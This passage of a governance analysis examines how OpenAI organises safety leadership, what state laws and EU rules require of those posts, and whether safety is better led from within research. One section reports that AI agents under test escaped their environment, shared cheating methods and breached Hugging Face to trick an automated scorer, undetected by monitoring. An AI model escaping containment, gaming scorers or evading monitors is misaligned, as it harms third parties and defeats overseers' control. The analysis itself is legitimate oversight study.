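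aidatumpoint draws the opposite conclusion. In the newsletter's view, Chen named faster releases as the source of the problem and then moved safety further from the people who set their pace. It points to GPT-5.6, which an OpenAI safety researcher, Micah Carroll, had said could behave in "concerning" misaligned ways when writing code as an agent. OpenAI responded with a new organisation chart and not with a slower schedule.

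That criticism is partly out of date. OpenAI paused some work on Astra within about a month of the reorganisation, so the new structure did not prevent a slowdown. There is little reason to credit Glaese with the pause, though, because it came after the Hugging Face break-in and no known report identifies who made the decision. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, spoke for the company at the August press briefing.

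Decision rights remain the weakest part of safety leaders' authority. Chen promised a role in shaping launches, but not the right to stop one. The framework gives a safety leader only one formal position, "the safety organization leader". Heidecke presumably held it in 2025, but it is unclear whether Glaese or Jain holds it now.

Glaese probably has more influence than Heidecke had over how OpenAI trains its models, but there is no proof that Glaese has more power than he had to hold back a finished one. Jain is responsible for a wider range of risks than Heidecke was but is further from Altman in the reporting line. OpenAI could resolve much of the uncertainty in the rewritten framework by saying which post "safety organization leader" refers to and whether the person in it can delay a launch.

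## What do laws and agreements with regulators require of these posts?

California, Delaware and New York do not require a frontier lab to have a head of safety, fill the post by a deadline or tell the public when its holder leaves. The European Union's code of practice comes closer, because labs that signed it have promised to decide who is responsible for severe risks, though they can divide up that responsibility in their own way. The safety post with the most legal protection is the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a seat on a nonprofit's board.

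### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, controlled by the original nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and could have challenged the plan, agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps the Safety and Security Committee inside the nonprofit. The committee can require safeguards and can halt a release even when a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI also agreed to a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions it covers. Zico Kolter, the committee's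 chair, testified that it had formally requested a delay twice and had held up other models by asking for more data before its final review.

Kolter must stay off the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and gets the same information as its directors. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes him as the "initial" chair, so the states expected that someone else might later hold the post. A successor would also have to sit only on the nonprofit's board. Neither state set a deadline for replacing a chair who leaves, or asked for expertise in AI.

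OpenAI must notify California before making any material change to the committee's authority. This rule probably would not apply to replacing Kolter as chair, because a new chair would have the same authority. OpenAI must also notify Delaware of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might include a new chair.

Within a year of the restructuring, the nonprofit's board must have a second director, besides Kolter, who is not on the company's board. Delaware Public Media (2025) reported this as a duty to add two independent members to the committee, but the official texts concern the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had not named this second director by September 2026, a month before the deadline. Paul Christiano, who joined the nonprofit's board that month, would meet Delaware's condition if he stays off the company's board. California's wording is narrower because it refers to a "current"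 director, which could mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025.

The California memorandum and Delaware's summary do not mention the heads of alignment, preparedness or safety systems. They could affect those posts indirectly, because the committee's members are part-time directors who depend on the company's staff for test results. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has its own staff for this oversight. If nobody were in charge of the tests, the committee could presumably refuse to approve a release until OpenAI appointed someone, though it is not known to have done so. It could also ask for staff, since the company must lend the nonprofit, free of charge, any employees it reasonably needs.

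California can take a dispute over the agreement to court. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, told Delaware Public Media that she was "not shy" about suing. Senior company staff must also be available to meet California's officials every quarter. An official could use one of these meetings to ask why a safety post was empty, but the vacancy would not break the agreement.

### California makes labs follow their own rules

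California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the full text.

Each of these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the developer's "internal governance practices" for making sure staff carry out the rest of it. The law does not require the developer to name a responsible person or employ a minimum number of safety staff.

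Under California's SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. This gives labs a reason to be vague about who is in charge. If a lab's framework promised that it would always have an officer like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, California could penalise it for leaving the post empty, but not if the framework promised only suitable governance.

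The *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's framework under SB 53, has a section on allocating responsibility that makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with SB 53 and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for the European code. It does not give either job to a named person or post. The head of preparedness appears only in a list of people and groups who "may" propose changes to the document, along with the head of safety systems, the general counsel and others.

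A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. Deleting a safety post from the framework might count as a material change, depending on the post's duties. Leaving a listed post vacant would not trigger the rule, because the framework's text would stay the same.

Labs also can't make materially false or misleading statements about how they are carrying out their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. OpenAI can keep quiet about a vacancy under this rule, but it would be taking a risk if it claimed that a head of preparedness was supervising its tests when the post was vacant.

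SB 53 protects safety staff more than it protects their posts. It bars a lab from punishing employees for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law if they work on the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause for the belief and report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the lab must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

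A head of safety who warned the attorney general about a release would probably be protected. Tomek Korbak, who said OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, would have a harder case under this part of the law, because it doesn't list outside nonprofits among those who can receive a protected report.

### New York dropped a rule on senior staff

New York came closer to a staffing rule in the first version of its RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. Developers had to write a safety protocol that would "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance", according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). They would not have needed a full-time head of safety, because they could have designated a general counsel with other duties. But if that person left, the developer would have needed to designate someone else to keep its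 protocol complete.

Hochul had signed the act on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed an amended version that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

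The new text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* no longer includes the line about senior personnel. It also lowers the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

Large developers will have to give the state the names of three contacts who can answer officials' questions. They must renew the filing every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially, and can be fined $1,000 a day for failing to file or to correct false information. The contacts could all be lawyers, but if a lab did list its head of safety, it would probably have to tell the state when that person left. The public would not learn of the departure from the state's published list, which will omit the contacts' details.

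A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules to carry out the act, and may consider requiring labs to report or publish further information. This could include notice when a safety leader leaves, although the office is not known to have proposed that.

### The European code asks who is responsible

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models. These companies can show they meet the duties by following the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which outside experts drafted.

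*Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists four kinds of responsibility that signatories agree to assign: oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance. A board committee would normally handle oversight, which means supervising the company's whole system for managing risk. Ownership means managing a particular risk, and falls to executives such as a head of research. Other people monitor how well those executives manage it, and assurance gives the board independent evidence that the system works.

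Companies can divide these responsibilities to suit their own structure. Under the code, one sufficient arrangement is to have at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, do the monitoring without also running research or product development.

OpenAI may find it hard to use that arrangement with its present safety leaders. Its vice-president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, oversees all the safety teams. If she counts as running research, OpenAI would need someone else to do the monitoring, perhaps its chief compliance officer, or have to defend a different arrangement. It may already have done either. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is only a public summary of the framework it uses for the EU. The summary gives oversight to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited and does not assign the other three responsibilities to anyone in particular.

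Signatories must also give enough staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible. The code does not set amounts, so it does not guarantee any team a fixed share of computing power like the 20% that OpenAI promised Superalignment. METR's (2025) template for frameworks under the code has a separate section on resources, but OpenAI's public summary does not.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are on the European Commission's list of signatories to the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one relevant to these posts. Meta refused to sign because it thought the code restricted innovation, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, so it has no duty under the code to assign the four responsibilities. It must still obey the AI Act, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that have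 not signed must show compliance by other means. The Commission could therefore still ask how Meta manages the same risks.

### If the post had been empty for ten months in 2026

Suppose OpenAI had left its head of preparedness post empty from January to October 2026 and had the Safety Advisory Group and several teams cover the work, as they did in 2025. This is close to what happened, since the post had a known holder only from February to July.

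| Rule | In force during those months? | Would the vacancy alone break it? | What could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general agreements | Yes | No | Defying the committee if it demanded an appointment |
| SB 53 | Yes | No | Skipping promised tests, or misleading the public about who ran them |
| RAISE Act | No | No | Nothing before 2027 |
| EU code | Yes, with enforcement from 2 August | Probably not | Leaving a responsibility with nobody, or with too few resources |

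Under SB 53, the case would depend on OpenAI's own framework. If the post were empty, one fewer person could propose changes to that document, but several others still could. For the months before OpenAI published the framework in May, California would presumably have used the Preparedness Framework, which does not mention the post.

The best case against OpenAI would come from the EU code. If the company had told the Commission only that several teams were sharing the work, officials could reasonably have asked which executive was responsible for monitoring. OpenAI could probably have satisfied them by naming an existing executive. The Commission could not enforce these rules until August 2026, so it could have acted only in the last three of the ten months.

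The agreements with the attorneys general also require the company's directors to consider only the mission, and ignore shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. If the board had voted to keep the post empty to save money, it would arguably have broken that rule. But the rule applies to the board, and managers usually decide whether to fill a post at this level. Sam Altman is both a director and the chief executive, so it would be harder to say whether the rule covered a decision he made himself.

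A lab that leaves one of these posts vacant is more likely to break the rules through missed work than through the vacancy itself. For example, a team without a leader might miss a test that OpenAI had promised to run, or fail to report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days. The state could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each failure, less than two years of the $555,000 annual salary OpenAI advertised for the post.

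### Share offerings

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States has to describe the main risks to its business and identify its top executives. OpenAI reportedly plans to start selling shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, according to Not For Private Gain. No known report addresses whether OpenAI or Anthropic names its safety leaders in any offering document or lists their loss as a risk.

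Companies often warn investors that they depend on key staff, so a general warning would reveal little about safety posts. OpenAI would tell investors more by naming the head of safety, or by saying that losing that person could delay a release.

A stock market listing would not necessarily make departures public either. Under US rules, a listed company has four business days to report the exit of a director, its chief executive, its finance chief or one of a few other top officers. The rule is unlikely to cover Saachi Jain, who is probably three levels below Altman. It probably would not cover Kolter's exit either, because he is a director of the nonprofit and not of the company that would sell the shares. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that his committee's contractual rights would survive the sale.

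## Is safety better led from within research or by a separate head?

A lab probably needs both safety staff within its research teams and a senior person outside those teams who can challenge them. The best data come from banking, where companies with stronger and more independent risk management fared better in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. No known study compares AI labs in this way. Since July 2026, OpenAI has been committed to leading safety from within research, and it is unclear who in its management can challenge the researchers from outside.

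### The case for leading safety from within research

Mark Chen and Greg Brockman both want OpenAI's safety staff closer to model development. Neither is known to have argued for this at length in public, but it is easy to make a strong case for it.

Researchers make most of the choices that shape a model's behaviour long before it is tested for release. They choose the tasks, the rewards and the tools the model can reach, and a separate safety team never hears about most of these choices. An embedded safety researcher can suggest a different reward on the day a colleague writes it, and the colleague will usually agree because the change is easy to make at that stage. A safety leader with a say in hundreds of these small decisions might make a model safer than one who can only block its release.

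TNW mostly criticises the way OpenAI split up its preparedness work, but it also argues that central teams can collect warnings that nobody acts on, and that the people writing the assessments are often not the people closest to the models. Many security organisations have moved their specialists into engineering teams for that reason.

The weakness of the argument is that some changes are very disruptive. Rewriting a reward may take a colleague an afternoon, but stopping a large training run may make the whole department miss its launch date. An embedded researcher who wants a run stopped has to ask a manager who also controls their promotion and computing time. Chen or Mia Glaese, who runs all the safety teams, might stop the run if the evidence were good enough, but OpenAI would then be relying on the restraint of executives who also have to deliver the model.

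### The case for a separate head

When Jan Leike resigned in 2024, he wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" (Fortune, 2024). He repeated his complaint about "shiny products" to the Financial Times after the preparedness change. Both remarks are more about the company's priorities than how it organises its staff, but critics of the reorganisations have used them in their arguments.

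The first argument for a separate head is that incentives can affect what a company's leaders hear about risks, even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose a monitor flags strange behaviour in one test out of every thousand. A research manager with a launch due next week can dismiss that as noise, while a head of safety can see it as a warning. If the head of safety reports to the research manager, the company's leaders may hear only that it was noise.

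The other argument is TNW's objection that no single team now holds "the whole picture" of the risks. A biology specialist might approve a model because it lacks the data to design a dangerous virus, and a cybersecurity specialist might approve it because its hacking skills are manageable. Neither would necessarily ask whether the model could use those skills to steal the data it lacks.

OpenAI's research leaders for severe risks all report to Saachi Jain, which is a fairly good answer to the worry that nobody has an overview. It does less to address the worry about incentives, because Jain reports to Glaese.

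Leike's own career is some evidence against separation. Superalignment was a separate team with two well-known leaders, but it reportedly never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it. A separate head can be denied resources or ignored, so to be much use, the post needs a budget and access to someone senior to the research managers.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether safety staff more often find problems too late, or find them in time and are overruled by their managers. Integration helps most in the first case, and separation helps most in the second. Labs publish very little about either. In OpenAI's worst known accident, staff did not notice what was happening until after the damage was done.

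### What happened at Hugging Face, and when

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises the company's 37-page account. OpenAI had given the agents a set of hacking problems, some of which may have been impossible, and a lot of time and computing power to solve them. The agents turned a file-sharing system into a message board, where they shared ways of cheating.

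OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate part of the episode. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents could already produce answers without solving the problems properly. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers.

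OpenAI did not discover its part in the breach until a week after the attack. Its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test. On 17 July it even contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

The dates matter for anyone who wants to blame the reorganisations.

| Date in 2026 | The incident | OpenAI's organisation |
|---|---|---|
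| About late March | | Sam Altman hands safety to Chen |
| May | Activity leading to the breach begins | |
| 8 July | Main part of the attack begins | |
| By 10 July | | Chen's memo puts all safety teams under Glaese |
| 11–13 July | Attack peaks | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents and says so publicly | |
| End of July | | Dylan Scandinaro stops leading preparedness |
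| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its account; METR and Redwood publish theirs | |

The July merger can't have caused the incident, because it became public two days after the main attack began and about two months after the agents started the activity that led to it. The preparedness change came even later. During that earlier activity, OpenAI had both a head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and a head of preparedness, Scandinaro.

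In March, Chen, the chief research officer, took charge of safety, which changed whom the head of safety reported to. A critic could date the integration from then, early enough to have mattered, but no known account connects the change to how anyone monitored the tests.

We also can't fairly conclude that separate heads are useless. We don't know whether Heidecke or Scandinaro had any authority over this test, or who decided to run it without the safeguards OpenAI uses on its public models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complained that OpenAI's account included essentially none of its employees' reasoning (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*). METR and Redwood examined only the events of 7 to 13 July. If a safety leader had asked for closer monitoring in May and been turned down, the public would probably not know.

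OpenAI's disclosures offer support for both sides. The company wrote that unintended communication between agents had risen sharply during training, which an embedded safety researcher would have been well placed to notice. But OpenAI also explained in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first treated the incident mainly as a security problem, and later understood that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. This favors a separate head, because it helps to have someone whose job covers both teams when a problem seems to belong to one and turns out to belong to the other.

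In August, Wired reported a "messy reorganization" among the alignment teams. Whichever design a company chooses, some safety staff may not know which problems they are responsible for during a reorganization.

### Restraint since the merger

The merged organisation has held models back. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after the incident, according to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI запроваджує нові запобіжні заходи після витоку даних Hugging Face*. Glaese told reporters that OpenAI had set requirements for safe development that depended on the level of risk. This suggests that Glaese, as the executive leading safety from within research, was helping to set the conditions, though it does not prove that Glaese ordered the pause.

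OpenAI then shelved the launch of an Astra model around the start of October because it failed the company's own safety tests. This is probably the best evidence for Chen's side, since the usual objection to integration is that nobody will stop the launch of a finished product.

But OpenAI had just had its worst accident, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. Most companies would be careful at such a time, however they organised safety. A better test would be a decision to delay a profitable model in a year when nothing had gone wrong.

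OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework for them. Embedded staff are the natural people to write such documentation because they know the run, but they are a poor choice to approve it because they would be judging their own work.

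### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI's safety team and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

Robinson wrote that OpenAI had succeeded through trial and error, by releasing models, looking for problems and then improving its guardrails. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this approach "guarantees periodic failures". He added that the failures were getting bigger as the systems became more capable.

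Robinson described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where engineers plan slowly and install several backups in case any one person makes a mistake. He argued that AI companies don't know how to work this way, but people in other industries do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

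OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. It also said it was ensuring that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That last promise comes closest to addressing Robinson's main complaint, which was about speed, but its effect depends on who decides what the company can safely manage.

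Some readers were less sympathetic. 爱范儿 reports a suggestion that people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. One commenter implied that they speak up once they have made their money. Disclosure is reasonable to ask for, but anyone who still holds OpenAI shares has a financial reason to keep quiet before the company goes public.

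Robinson's essay leaves open whether a separate head is better. For nearly all of his three and a half years at OpenAI, safety systems had its own head and had not yet merged with research. If launches were already too rushed then, having a separate head did not slow them enough. His comparison with nuclear power still supports some independence, because a backup is of little use if the same pressure can disable both it and the main safeguard.

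### What American banks' losses suggest

Banks have had a similar argument about their risk managers, and their published losses provide some evidence. *Stronger risk controls, lower risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, Journal of Finance, 2013) tested whether banks with stronger and more independent risk management took less risk.

They scored each bank on a "risk management index", which they compiled by hand from annual reports and other public filings. The index reflects whether a bank had an officer responsible for risk across the whole company, how important that officer was in the organisation, and how well the board of directors oversaw risk. The sample was 72 listed bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which together held 78% of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

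Their main measure of danger was "tail risk", the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days each year, which is about 12 or 13 days. If the shares fell by an average of 6% on those days, the bank's tail risk was 6%.

Banks that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk during the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. They also had a smaller share of bad loans, higher profits relative to their assets, and better share returns. Ellul and Yerramilli then compared each bank with itself over time, from 1995 to 2010. A bank tended to have lower tail risk the year after it scored higher. This comparison rules out explanations based on permanent differences between banks, such as one bank always having had better managers.

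It is harder to show that the risk officers caused the improvement. A cautious bank might both take fewer risks and appoint a powerful risk officer, so the appointment may reflect the bank's caution rather than explain its lower risk. Evidence from after the 1998 Russian financial crisis gives this some support. The banks with the highest tail risk that year had weaker risk management over the following decade and did not strengthen it more than other banks did, so their attitude to risk seems to have persisted despite their losses.

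Ellul and Yerramilli concluded from further statistical tests that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not explain the whole result, though they acknowledged that the two explanations are very difficult to separate. They also considered that banks might appoint risk managers with no real power just to satisfy regulators. If every bank had done so, the scores would probably have been unrelated to losses.

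The study supports having a powerful risk officer more than any particular organisation chart. Its index combines the officer's importance with the quality of the board's oversight, so it can't be used to estimate how much OpenAI would gain by moving Jain one step closer to Altman in the reporting line. The study isn't evidence against embedding more junior staff in research. Tail risk also measures losses to a bank's shareholders, while an AI accident could mostly hurt people who own no shares in the lab.

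Banks that scored higher on risk management earned better share returns during the crisis but not in ordinary years, so investors may not have valued it until they needed it. OpenAI is about to go public, and its future shareholders might not press for a powerful head of safety before an accident either.

### Three lines of defence

Many companies have both embedded and independent risk staff. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, explained how AI companies could do the same.

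The first line is the people who build and sell the product and manage the risks it creates. At an AI lab these are research leads, and responsibility runs up through their managers to an executive such as the chief scientist. The second line provides expertise to the first, but also monitors and challenges it. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board.

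Chen's reorganisation fits the first line well. If research managers are responsible for the risks of their own models, it makes sense to give them safety staff. It fits the second line less well, because Glaese leads both research staff and the people who would have to challenge them. In Schuett's model, a chief risk officer reports to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee. OpenAI could leave its embedded researchers where they are and have one safety leader report to both in the same way.

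Critics of the model often point out that second-line staff may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Integration would solve this problem, because embedded staff see much more. But it would aggravate another problem critics warn about, which is that second-line staff who work too closely with people chasing profits come to share their attitude to risk. A lab can reduce that danger by having someone outside research evaluate the embedded staff.

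In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk, and several companies that used it still had scandals, possibly because they applied it badly. Critics also argue that when several people are in charge of a risk, no one takes real responsibility for it. The model's wide use shows that embedded and independent staff can work in the same company, but it is weaker evidence that combining them prevents accidents.

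### Can outside assessors supply the independence?

OpenAI has started to use outside evaluators as a source of independence. Altman promised on 12 September that they would get "employee-like access", and on 16 November the company named four organisations that would work inside it. OpenAI had already argued in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help protect it against blind spots.

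Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the announcements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) show that the assignments differ a good deal.

| Assessor | Main task | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Team of six for four months; two public reports |
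| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
| Goodfire | Study the inside of models to help monitor and correct training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

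Transluce's terms let it bypass the managers who ship models and take a dispute directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its complete, unredacted findings. The committee can halt a release, so an outsider's warning could reach people with the power to act on it without first going through Glaese or Chen. Jain is not known to have a comparable written right.

OpenAI still keeps considerable control. It approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An internal-only research model was the main driver of the Hugging Face attack, so the public might never see Transluce's findings about the kind of model that has caused the most trouble. Transluce can at least report which requests OpenAI refused, and it says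 its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Other researchers made the same complaint about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

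The four are not equally independent either. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's assignment looked a lot like contract work, and relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. It would be odd to count Goodfire as a check on the people it is meant to help, even if its work is very useful.

Even with better access, the assessors would do a different job from a head of safety. They resemble Schuett's third line, which checks how well a company manages its risks. OpenAI's more obvious gap is in the second line, where someone has to challenge researchers daily as they plan a training run. The first assessments also concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they leave much of the preparedness work, such as testing whether models could help with biological weapons, to OpenAI's own staff. Any of those staff who think a launch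 should wait still have to persuade a manager inside research or appeal to someone above that manager.
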